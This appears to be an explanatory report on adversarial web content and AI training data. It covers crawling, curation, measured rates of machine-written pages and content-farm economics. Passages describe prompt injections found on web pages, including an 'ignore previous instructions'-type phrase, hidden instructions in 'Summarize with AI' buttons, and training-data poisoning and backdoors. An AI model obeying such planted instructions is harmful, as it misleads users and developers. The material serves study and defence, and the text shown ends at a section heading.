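# Adversarial content on the web and the future of training AI on internet text

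## How web pages become training data, and what makes some of them adversarial

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Its developer trains it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and by learning to predict each token from the ones before it, the model acquires grammar, facts, arguments and habits of speech. Most of this text comes from the open web, meaning pages that people and crawlers can access without payment or login. People wrote most of those pages for human readers or search engines, but some now publish text to change what an AI system recommends, asserts or does. Developers who collect the web in bulk collect that text too.

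The answers to three questions depend a good deal on how web pages become training data: how fast the share of such text will grow, whether developers will give up the open web for text that they license, select or check, and, if they do, who can still train a trustworthy model. Few chatbot users ever see this process, so it helps to follow a single page through it.

### From a web page to a trained model

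Suppose a gardener publishes a guide to pruning apple trees, and a stranger leaves a comment under it praising one brand of fungicide.

A web page can become training data only after a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, fetches it. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of this archive. Most studies of the web's make-up use it too, partly because they have no better source. Developers often treat the way they build their datasets as a trade secret, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues point out in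 *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

The archive is a sample. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, put that month's crawl at 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, but Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive is "very, very small" beside the number of addresses that exist. To choose among them, the crawler favours domains with a high harmonic centrality. For a domain v the score is

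H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u),

summed over all other domains u, where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. If three domains link to the gardener's directly and ten more are two links away, the score is 3 × 1 + 10 × ½ = 8. Spammers find this score harder to inflate than PageRank, the measure that Google made famous, according to Common Crawl's *cc-webgraph-statistics*. The arithmetic bears that out up to a point. A thousand freshly registered domains that link to the gardener add one point each, while a popular domain sits a few links away from most of the 119.7 million domains in Common Crawl's summer 2026 graph and should score in the tens of millions. A single link from that popular domain, though, brings the gardener almost as close to everyone else. So an outsider's best move at this step is to earn or buy one good link, or to write on a page that already has one, as the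 stranger did.

The gardener could also keep the crawler out with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, as The New York Times does. In practice, it isn't always clear what counts as the "open" web. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archive holds millions of paywalled articles, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl called several of the Atlantic article's claims false and misleading.

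The saved page is code, much of it for menus, scripts and layout. Extraction software keeps only the running text. Most advertisements are lost at this stage because their content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Comments usually stay, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

Extraction is the first part of what developers call curation. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI on its open model of that name, describes the remaining steps and gives document counts. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, none later than December 2024. It used simple rules to remove blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion documents.

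Deduplication cut the number to 9.7 billion. Two-thirds of the documents were exact copies of others. Among near-copies, the institute kept the one crawled most recently, so a slightly altered copy can replace an older original. It also removed repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more. The stranger's forty-word comment is about half that length, so that rule wouldn't remove it even if it appeared under ten thousand gardening guides.

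Next, a small program called a classifier scores each document's quality by comparing it with examples of good text (here, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations) and with a sample of ordinary web pages. The score measures only how closely the document resembles the good examples, so a page about the fungicide can score well even if the fungicide doesn't work.

The last step before training is mixing the data. The institute sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then set each topic's share by comparing many very small models trained on different mixtures. Science and software ended up with far more weight than they have on the web. In the final mix, 3.15 billion web documents supply 76% of the tokens, and academic papers and code supply most of the rest. Those web documents are one in eighty of the documents originally captured, but a distinct page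 had a better chance of being included, because the original count includes repeated crawls of the same pages.

Graf and colleagues divide the path from web page to training corpus by who controls each stage. Site owners decide whether strangers can post, crawler operators decide what to fetch and save, and AI developers decide what to keep during curation. An outsider controls none of these decisions and has only some chance of getting a text through each stage. The product of those chances is the inclusion probability, which is how likely a text placed on a web page is to end up in a finished training corpus. The Allen Institute and others release their filters, so an outsider can test a draft against them before posting it. A company that keeps its curation process secret prevents such testing, but also prevents outside researchers from checking how well the process works.

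Training starts at this point, and the developer decides nearly everything from here on. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, draws on the full mix, which is 5.93 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the next stage, mid-training, as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills such as mathematics. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. For the Olmo 3 family, it used 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining mix, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Developers write, buy or generate most post-training data, so a web comment has little chance of ending up in it. Some text from the public still gets in, however. Of the roughly 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's first post-training step, 302,406 came from WildChat,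 a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, according to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

### What makes a page adversarial

Adversarially optimized content is text that someone publishes to change how a machine ranks, cites, answers or behaves, against the interest of the machine's developer or users. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give a clear example in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They found 540 pages on a single host with commands for AI systems to disregard all earlier instructions, treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and trust no other.

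Much of what people dislike about the web falls outside this definition. Machine-written text is text that a language model generated or substantially edited, for whatever purpose. Common Crawl found some harmless examples when it studied llms.txt files, short guides to a website that owners write for AI systems. In 287 of them, it found citation markers that ChatGPT leaves behind when someone copies its answer. The owners had apparently let a chatbot describe their site, which is lazy but not adversarial. Text that is merely poor can also mislead without being intended to affect a machine, as when a gardener gives the wrong month for pruning.

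Honest persuasion is harder to separate from adversarial content. A nursery that lists true reasons to buy its trees wants to influence both people and machines, but readers can check its reasons. Persuasion turns into manipulation gradually, as the same 584,107 files show. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) graded 3,793 of them as mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages. It graded 102 as promotional, with lines such as "do not mention competitors", and ten as outright attacks, though six of those ten proved to be false alarms when read. A request to focus on certain pages is probably fair, but an instruction to hide competitors from the person asking is not, because that person wanted a comparison. Google draws a similar line for its search engine, where the definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate AI-generated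 responses. It added that wording on 15 May 2026 to clarify existing rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

Three groups produce this content. People seeking money want AI to recommend them. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, so that clicking one told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies. People seeking political influence, including state propagandists, want chatbots to repeat their version of events. Both groups use the model to influence its users. The third group wants to damage the AI system itself. For example, Google's threat researchers found a site owner who lured AI readers to a page of text that never stops loading. There is no sharp line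 between this group and site owners who only want crawlers to leave them alone, but simply asking crawlers to stay away is not an attack.

### Retrieval and training

A web page can affect a chatbot's answer through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the system fetches pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. In training, the page helps set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, before anyone asks the question.

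Retrieval is fast, and its effects are easy to undo. If the fungicide comment distorts an answer, the operator can check which pages the system fetched and block the site by the next day. Google may take action against sites that use spam tactics to get into its AI answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

Web text takes a long time to affect a model through training, and its effect is hard to remove. The Olmo 3 report appeared in December 2025, but the newest web pages in the pretraining mix date from December 2024, so comments posted in between did not affect that model. Once a text has shaped the weights, its effect persists with web search switched off and carries over into products that other people build on the model, and nobody can find the responsible weight and delete it. Researchers call it poisoning when someone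 places text in training data to give the model a behaviour or belief that its developer does not want. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, so the model passes ordinary tests.

Graf and colleagues warn that removing a planted effect may require training the model again from scratch. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, everything before post-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, and the institute that developed it puts the cost of the whole development run at $2.75 million. Leading commercial models cost far more. Further training may weaken the effect for much less money, but only experiments can show how reliably it does so.

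The two routes also suit different texts. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found are in headers, code comments and metadata, which browsers do not display. Software that extracts the running text of a page should discard most of these before training, so they are a much greater threat to AI agents that read the raw page than to models later trained on the extracted text.

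### Stock and flow

A hypothetical web starts with 1,000 pages, all honest. Each year it gains 100 pages, 20 of them adversarial, and loses none. The adversarial share of new pages (the flow) is 20% every year. The adversarial share of all pages online (the stock) is 1.8% after one year (20 of 1,100), 6.7% after five (100 of 1,500), and still only 10% after ten. After five years, one newspaper could correctly report that 20% of new pages are adversarial, and another that 6.7% of all pages are.

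A training corpus matches neither figure. Of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl, Paris and colleagues count 0.7 billion at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited, and a new address may still hold an old page. A developer who pools a hundred crawls, as the Allen Institute did, collects a lot of old text. A developer who wants a model that knows about recent events uses more new text, and so picks up any problems in it sooner.

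### Licensed, curated, verified and synthetic data

Developers who distrust the open web can turn to four kinds of data, which are easily confused. Licensed data is text that a developer uses under an agreement with its owner. The agreement covers only the right to use the text, so a gardening forum can license its whole archive, including its fungicide comments. Curated data is text that someone chose by source or quality, with or without a licence. The web portion of Olmo 3's mix is heavily curated, but nobody checked the claims in it.

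Verified data has passed a check of its origin, date or correctness, by a person or a program. A program can check the answer to a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot verify most of what people write about subjects such as wars or medicines. A check also covers only the property it tests, so a page with a verified date may still be false, and its owner may never have agreed to its use.

Synthetic data is text that a developer generates with its own models. It can still contain claims that strangers planted on the web, because developers produce some of it by having a model rewrite web pages. When Graf and colleagues put planted text through such rewriting, about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims came out intact. The rewriting removed most of the cruder attacks, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense.

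None of the four labels, then, is enough to make a model trustworthy. Here, a trustworthy model is one whose developer can give evidence that no outsider has planted behaviour or claims in it. Such a model can still be wrong, or biased in ways its developer chose. A model that nobody has tampered with is not trustworthy in this sense if its developer has no way to show that.

### Why nobody knows the adversarial share

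Nobody measures the adversarial share of the web directly, because whether a page is adversarial depends on its purpose. A satisfied customer and a paid promoter may praise the same fungicide in the same words. Researchers therefore count things that are easier to observe and use them as proxies.

Khodayari and colleagues made one of the most direct counts so far. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases of the "ignore previous instructions" type, reviewed the matches, and confirmed 12,075 embedded instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The total adversarial share could be much larger, because a page that argues for a false claim in ordinary prose contains none of those phrases. The count also includes text that is arguably not adversarial. In their full dataset, which adds pages from two other sources, roughly 4,000 instructions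 are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, while roughly 1,500 are meant to manipulate someone's reputation. Google's researchers ran a similar search and found that most of the raw matches were benign, many of them in articles about this kind of attack.

Broader proxies err in the other direction. The share of machine-written pages includes every product description that shopkeepers draft with chatbots, and it leaves out propaganda that people wrote by hand. A count of content farms, sites that publish large amounts of cheap text to earn money from visits, includes many whose owners do not care what AI systems output. Spending on generative engine optimization, which means writing pages so that AI answer systems cite or recommend them, includes money from honest marketers as well as cheats. These figures can also change when the amount of adversarial content does not. For example,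 the number of machine-written pages could double in a year when the number of planted claims stayed flat.

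## What crawl samples show about machine-written text

Machine-written text is only a rough proxy for adversarial text, but researchers can at least sample it. Between April and October 2026, four teams published estimates of how common machine-written text is, based on pages from web archives. Each team used a detector, a program that predicts from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. Their main estimates are 10%, 24%, 35% and 50%. The figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things. The gap between two teams that used the same archive and the same detector is harder to explain.

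### Pages already online

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, drew the largest sample, 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many others link to it and how well linked those are, and divided the ranking into six tiers. They included all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier, because a simple random sample would have included very few of them, and sampled the other tiers. They then weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its number in the snapshot. About 58% of captured pages qualified, meaning that software could extract at least 500 characters of running text, or about 80 English words.

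An estimated 23.6% of qualifying pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure from the same archive in their Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls, the last in July 2026, and included pages of any length. In that last crawl, 10% of the pages showed significant signs that a model had written or substantially edited them.

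### Newly published pages

The share should be higher among new pages than among all pages, since chatbots wrote almost nothing on the web before late 2022. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing on about 35% of the July 2026 pages that carried a date after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date, so this figure is based on at most 1,500 pages, and those pages aren't typical. They tend to be articles and blog posts, which are probably more machine-written than pages such as forum threads. If dated pages were typical, a 10% share overall would mean that only about a quarter of the English pages in the crawl were newer than ChatGPT, which seems low.

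Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also estimated about 35%, for mid-2025. They aimed to sample 10,000 addresses a month that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, had first saved that month, with at most one per host. They kept the longest paragraph from each page and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. Each of their "newly published websites" is therefore a single paragraph from a single page. An old page the archive found late also counts as new, which should lower the figure somewhat.

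The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). Graphite took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, each with a publication date and at least 100 words, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. Mostly machine-written articles made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

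Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that Graphite is a digital marketing agency. Graphite works in search marketing, and its clients have a direct interest in whether cheap machine-written articles are worth publishing. It attributes the plateau to publishers learning that they aren't, because they do badly in search results. That may be right, but the evidence is another Graphite study. The agency released its classifications without the web addresses, so outsiders can recalculate the averages but can't easily look up the articles.

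| Study | Pages sampled | What counts as machine-written | Correction for detector errors | Latest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | Common Crawl, all languages, at least 500 characters | Written or edited by a model | Yes | 23.6% of pages online (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Common Crawl, English, any length | Written or substantially edited by a model | No | 10% of pages online (July 2026) |
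| Dolezal and colleagues | Internet Archive, English, one page per host | Written by or with a model | No | About 35% of newly archived pages (mid-2025) |
| Graphite | Common Crawl, dated English articles | Mostly written by or with a model | Errors measured but not subtracted | 49.9% of new articles (early 2026) |

Edited text made up a small share of Graphite's sample, so including or excluding it makes little difference to the results. One detector labelled 6.4% of articles as a mixture of human and machine writing, and another found AI-assisted text in 1.9%.

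These four studies are also not fully independent, because all of them use at least one detector from the company Pangram. Pangram gave research credits or a grant to two of the teams, and both state that it had no say in their work.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags some pages that people wrote and misses some that models wrote. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. A researcher who knows both can work back from the flagged share to the true one:

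true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect tests of disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows that it follows from simple arithmetic. The share of pages flagged is the sum of the machine-written pages the detector caught, sensitivity × true share, and the human pages it wrongly flagged, (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share). Solving for the true share gives the formula.

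The Pew figures make a convenient example. In crawls from before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged about 1% of pages. The Pew Research Center attributes these mostly to error, so 99% is a fair guess for specificity. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sensitivity is 75%. A flagged share of 10% then becomes

(0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.74 ≈ 12.2%.

If models wrote 122 of 1,000 pages, the detector would flag about 91 of them (three-quarters) and about 9 of the other 878 (1%), for a total of 100 pages, or 10%.

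The estimated share depends heavily on the two error rates. If the detector caught half of the machine-written pages, the same 10% would imply a true share of 18.4%. If it caught 75% but wrongly flagged 4.5% of human pages, the true share would be 7.8%. A detector that flags human and machine-written pages equally often is useless, and the formula divides by zero.

Researchers usually estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on text written before LLMs were widely used. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied the correction to scientific papers, using papers from 2020 to 2022 to estimate the false-positive rate. They also assumed that the detector caught all machine-written text, which can make their estimate of how much there is too low, but not too high.

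Visokay and colleagues went further and let the error rates vary with a page's language, and the false-positive rate also with its length, link tier and domain name ending. They set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a standard test collection, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors cluster by site, so the team suspects that page templates cause them. They also ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which the first detector had flagged, so the earlier flags were almost certainly mistakes.

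Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody has a labelled collection of machine-written pages from the real web. The team relied on test collections instead, where the detector caught 72% of fully machine-written English texts in one large benchmark but only 36% of machine-written texts in other languages. English-only pages, where the detector works best, contribute about 12 of the 23.6 points in the headline figure. Nearly all the rest comes from bilingual pages, where the false-positive rate is very high, and from pages without English, where the detector misses most machine text.

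The team also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on every page with English on it. Binoculars judges a text by how predictable it is to a pair of language models. It caught 34% to 73% of the machine-written texts in the test collections, but only 8% to 13% of the pages that the first detector flagged in the most recent crawls. Either Binoculars works poorly on current web pages or many of the first detector's flags are wrong. In the team's statistical model, the first explanation holds and Binoculars is close to uninformative, so in practice the estimate depends on one detector.

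The main model's estimate also assumes that the detector's error rates shift at most once, after 2021, and then stay constant. Under that assumption, fourteen alternative versions of the model put the August 2026 share between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a small pilot, the team instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually from crawl to crawl. The estimated share at the end of the series then ranged from 9% to 22%, and it declined in the last stretch instead of accelerating. Both versions fit the pilot data about equally well, so the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is much narrower than the real uncertainty.

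### Why one detector gives both 10% and 33%

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages are machine-written, more than three times the figure from Bestvater and colleagues. Both teams ran Pangram's open model on Common Crawl pages, and their latest crawls are only a month apart. Language doesn't explain the gap, because the estimate for pages without English is lower, at 17.0%, so restricting the comparison to English makes the gap wider.

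The choice of pages explains much of the difference between the two estimates. If English pages pass the 500-character test as often as other pages do, and none of the discarded pages is machine-written, the 32.8% becomes about 19% of all English pages. The Pew team also gave the detector all the text on a page, including menus and footers, and a machine-written article surrounded by ordinary menus looks less machine-written. Visokay and colleagues calculate that under these conditions their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. The Pew figure of 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it.

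Different cut-offs may explain the remaining difference. Bestvater and colleagues chose one that matched the results of Pangram's commercial product, and at that cut-off the detector flagged about 1% of old pages, compared with 4.5% for the other team. A stricter cut-off also misses more machine-written text. The two Pangram products gave the same verdict on 96% of the 62,370 pages used to compare them, but two detectors that each flag few pages would agree about 90% of the time by chance.

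As of mid-2026, between a tenth and a fifth of all English web pages seem to be machine-written, and perhaps a third of those with a substantial amount of text. The evidence that the share has risen is stronger than the evidence for its current level.

### Can new articles level off while the total speeds up?

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found faster growth in the machine-written share of all pages over almost the same period. In the simplest case, these results would contradict each other.

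Imagine that 10% of the pages in a crawl are machine-written, that new pages replace a fifth of the crawl each year, and that half of the new pages are machine-written. If the pages that drop out are a fair sample of the crawl, the share rises each year by

replacement rate × (share among new pages − share among all pages).

In the first year that is 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8 points, which brings the total to 18%. In the second year it is 0.2 × (50 − 18) = 6.4 points. Growth slows as the share in the stock approaches the share in the flow. If only old human-written pages disappeared, the gain would hold steady at 10 points a year.

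For the total to grow faster, something else has to change, possibly turnover. If new pages replaced 35% of the crawl in the second year, the gain would be 11.2 points instead of 6.4. The published English figures imply a change of about that size. The machine-written share of English pages grew by 6.7 points a year in 2023 and 2024 and by 10.8 points a year after that. Given Graphite's flow figures, those rates would require new or rewritten pages to have replaced about two-fifths of English pages each year since early 2025, up from a little over a quarter. This estimate is rough, but such turnover isn't absurd for an archive in which a third of one month's pages came from addresses it had never crawled before.

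The two studies also cover different pages. Graphite counted dated English articles and left out product pages, company home pages and everything in other languages. The machine-written share of those pages could still be rising toward the level found in articles. On bilingual pages, for instance, growth in that share sped up from 2.7 points a year to 9.2. Owners can also rewrite old pages with a chatbot, which increases the number of machine-written pages without adding new articles.

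The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of the detector, as the pilot with a drifting error rate suggests. The Pew data are some evidence that it is real. The flagged share of .com pages rose by about 1.9 points a year between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, and by 3.9 points over the following year. But that series uses the same detector, so a growing tendency to flag human pages would affect both. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 only on pages from before 2022, because the company charges by the word. Running it on a few thousand pages from each of the last few crawls would be a cheap and fairly decisive test. Until someone does that, the accelerating stock is a less certain finding than the flat flow, though the two are compatible.

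### Where the machine-written pages are

Machine-written text is most common on domains that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues put its share at 11.6% of pages in their top tier and 27.5% in the bottom tier, which makes up nine-tenths of all domains. The top tier includes WordPress.org, Yahoo, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The small sites they list from the two lowest tiers include a Louisville dog-walking service, a German hair salon and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The gap barely narrows when they compare pages of similar language, length and domain type.

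Part of it depends on the correction. Before 2022, the detector wrongly flagged 7.9% of English pages in the top tier and 2.7% in the bottom one, so the model subtracts much more for the top tier. If the detector now makes fewer of those mistakes, the top tier has more machine-written text than estimated.

The team also reports that the two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021, which is only somewhat more than their 70.5% share of the pages.

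A page's domain ending is another strong predictor of machine-written text. The same study finds such text on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Bestvater and colleagues find the same order at lower levels in samples from 2026, with around 10% for .com, 4.6% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov. Their tenfold difference between .com and .gov is uncertain because they had only 669 .gov pages from the first half of 2026, and the detector flagged about five of them. In the first study's larger sample, the difference is closer to fivefold.

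Longer pages are also more likely to contain machine-written text. About 30% of pages with 300 words or more do, twice the share among pages under 150 words. This comparison assumes that the detector catches machine text equally well at every length. If it misses more on short pages, the true difference is smaller. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) instead looks for whole websites that consist mostly of machine-written text.

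A developer who favours well-linked and institutional sites should therefore collect less machine-written text than the crawl average. Quality filters may not have the same effect. For example, the examples of good text used for Olmo 3's web data classifier include chatbot conversations, which chatbot prose presumably resembles.

### Intent, newer models and missing pages

The samples measure whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but not why it was written. Machine-written pages also aren't clearly less accurate than human-written ones. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from the pages in their sample and found no more errors in months with more machine-written text. This is a weak test because it has only one data point per month, but it doesn't support the idea that a machine-written page is probably false. The share of machine-written text also isn't, by itself,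 evidence that training on such text harms a model.

Detectors may also miss text from newer models. The non-English test collection that Visokay and colleagues used contains only output from 2023-era models. Graphite tested newer models, and its detectors missed less than 5% of articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But it generated those articles with a single plain prompt and didn't test drafts rewritten by a person. Someone who publishes text to manipulate AI systems has a good reason to disguise it, so the samples are probably least reliable for adversarial pages, which matter most here.

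Finally, the samples cover only pages that the archives captured. They miss sites that block crawlers and posts behind logins or inside apps, and the length limits in three of the four studies exclude most short comments and reviews. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) came across two such gaps while looking for pages that opponents of AI had set up to serve generated text. One site blocks AI crawlers. Another assembles its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without its content. These gaps could bias estimates for the whole web in either direction. If the sites that block crawlers are mostly newspapers and other publishers with paid writers, the archive has a larger machine-written share than the web does, and a developer who trains on the archive gets that larger share.

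## What market evidence shows about content farms and writing for AI search

Many people publish machine-written pages to make money. The content farm is the simplest case, because its owner wants nothing from a page except the advertising income that visitors bring. For each page, the owner's profit is

visits × revenue per visit − cost of writing and hosting.

### What cheap writing does to the sum

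Graphite puts the price of a human-written article at "hundreds of dollars", so this estimate uses $200. Content farms don't publish accounts, so it also assumes one cent of revenue per visit, five cents for a model to write the article, and five cents to set up and host the page. The setup and hosting figure is at least plausible, because 404 Media, a technology news site, found freelancers selling ready-made automated news sites for $10 to $300 each, which is at most three cents a page on a site with 10,000 pages.

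| Case | Visits per page | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person writes | 100 | $1.00 | $200.05 | −$199.05 |
| A model writes | 100 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| A model writes, search engines cut visits by 80% | 20 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| A model writes, search engines cut visits by 95% | 5 | $0.05 | $0.10 | −$0.05 |

A page written by a model breaks even at 10 visits, compared with about 20,000 for one written by a person, and few topics are too obscure to attract 10 visits.

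A search engine can still make the business unprofitable by ranking the pages lower, but a mild penalty may backfire. After the 80% cut, each page still earns ten cents, so an owner who wants the old income back needs nine times as many pages and can afford to make them. New pages lose money only when the cut passes 90%. A cut that large can stop owners from adding pages, but the old ones tend to stay online because the owner has already paid for the writing and only has to cover the hosting.

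Brown Brothers Media bought established news sites and filled them with many thousands of machine-written articles a month, as Harrison Dupré and Christian report in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (2026). In 2025, the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't easily check. At the assumed one cent per view, 50 million views would bring in $500,000 a month. The company halted publication in September 2026, at least for now, according to the same reporters' follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026).

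### Classifying whole sites

The best evidence on how common such sites are comes from *DeGenTWeb*, which labels whole websites because even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag a large share of the sites it identifies. If 50 of 1,000 sites are machine-written, a detector that catches all of them but also flags 1% of the human-written sites will wrongly flag nine or ten, so about one in six flagged sites is human-written. Checking several pages from each site lets the detector's occasional mistakes average out.

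The researchers take 15 pages per site, each with at least 200 tokens of English prose, and drop pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. They score each page with Binoculars, the detector that measures how predictable a text is. They then summarize the site's scores as nine numbers, the values below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the pages fall. A simple classifier uses these numbers to classify the site as mostly machine-written or not.

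In tests, this method wrongly flagged 0.12% of sites archived in 2014, including one that hosts the Bible, which language models have almost memorized. It missed 1.5% of sites whose text the researchers had replaced with model-written text, and 2% to 3% of sites made with two commercial AI website builders. When it had only one page per site, it missed 15%.

Those miss rates are out of date. In September 2026, the researchers made 67 new sites with one of the same builders, and the method missed all of them. It also missed every test site they generated with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all 67, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. These misses suggest that Binoculars, not Pangram's open model, was wrong when the two disagreed about recent crawl pages.

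*DeGenTWeb* applied the method to 117,069 sites in Common Crawl. Of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. The share reached 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then dipped, and was 20.9% for 2026. The researchers suspect it dipped because newer models evade the detector, and their tests make that likely. The 2026 figure is also based on only 2,839 sites.

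The 20.9% is a share of newly appearing sites, because the researchers dated each site by its earliest sampled page, though the paper's summary describes it as a share of sites archived in 2026. Across all sites from 2020 to 2026, the share is 7.3%. Both figures leave out most small sites, since only about one in eleven of the sites first selected had 15 usable pages.

### Who owns these sites and how they earn

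About 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in Common Crawl have a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites, but a financial motive doesn't make a site a content farm. Of the 10,070 mostly machine-written sites that the researchers examined across their crawl and search samples, 36% belong to service businesses such as plumbers and clinics, and 14% are online shops. Editorial sites and sites that earn commission on product links, the two types closest to a content farm, together make up 39%.

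The sites seem to make their money from people who visit once. Only 3.1% offer subscriptions or ask for donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and fewer use newsletter tools. They are more likely to carry Google's AdSense, which accepts small publishers, and less likely to use advertising networks that demand quality. The evidence is indirect because the researchers looked at the software on the pages and had no visitor records.

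Many machine-written sites also share an owner. Sites with the same AdSense number send their ad income to the same account. Of the machine-written sites with an AdSense number, 17.3% share it with another site in the sample, about twice the rate for other sites. The largest group has 18 sites on subjects as narrow as eggs, each with one invented author, and over 290,000 posts in all. Those posts would have cost about $14,500 at the assumed five cents each, compared with about $58 million at $200 each.

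Another group of 32 near-identical sites carries no advertising. They all link to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to improve their search ranking, so human visits hardly matter to the owners of the 32 sites.

Content farms also benefit from old addresses. Two-thirds of the machine-written sites that *DeGenTWeb* found through Bing used addresses that existed before 2023. About a third of those addresses had been unused, parked or dormant. One had belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Most of the other sites switched to machine writing and then published faster, with a median of 2.3 times as many newly archived pages as before ChatGPT. An old address may still have links from respectable sites, and Common Crawl favours well-linked domains, so buying one is probably also a good way to get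 text into training data.

### Counting content farms

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, keeps the best-known list of AI content farms. It includes a site if a substantial part of the content is machine-written, this isn't disclosed, and an ordinary reader would assume that people wrote it. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had found 3,006 such sites, more than double the number a year before, and was adding 300 to 500 a month. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, report that the list covers 16 languages and that programmatic advertising, which places ads automatically without regard to a site's quality, often funds the sites.

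Some of the growth may come from better detection, since NewsGuard had just automated part of it. The total is also far too low. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found over 4,000 sites by July 2025, most of them in French. A year later, he had found more than 15,000 in French alone, and fewer than 300 operators ran most of them, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (Axios, 2026) describes one group that left its prompts visible in its sites' code. Lists like these show that the business exists and that a small number of operators run much of it, but they are a poor guide to its size.

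### Did poor search ranking stop the growth?

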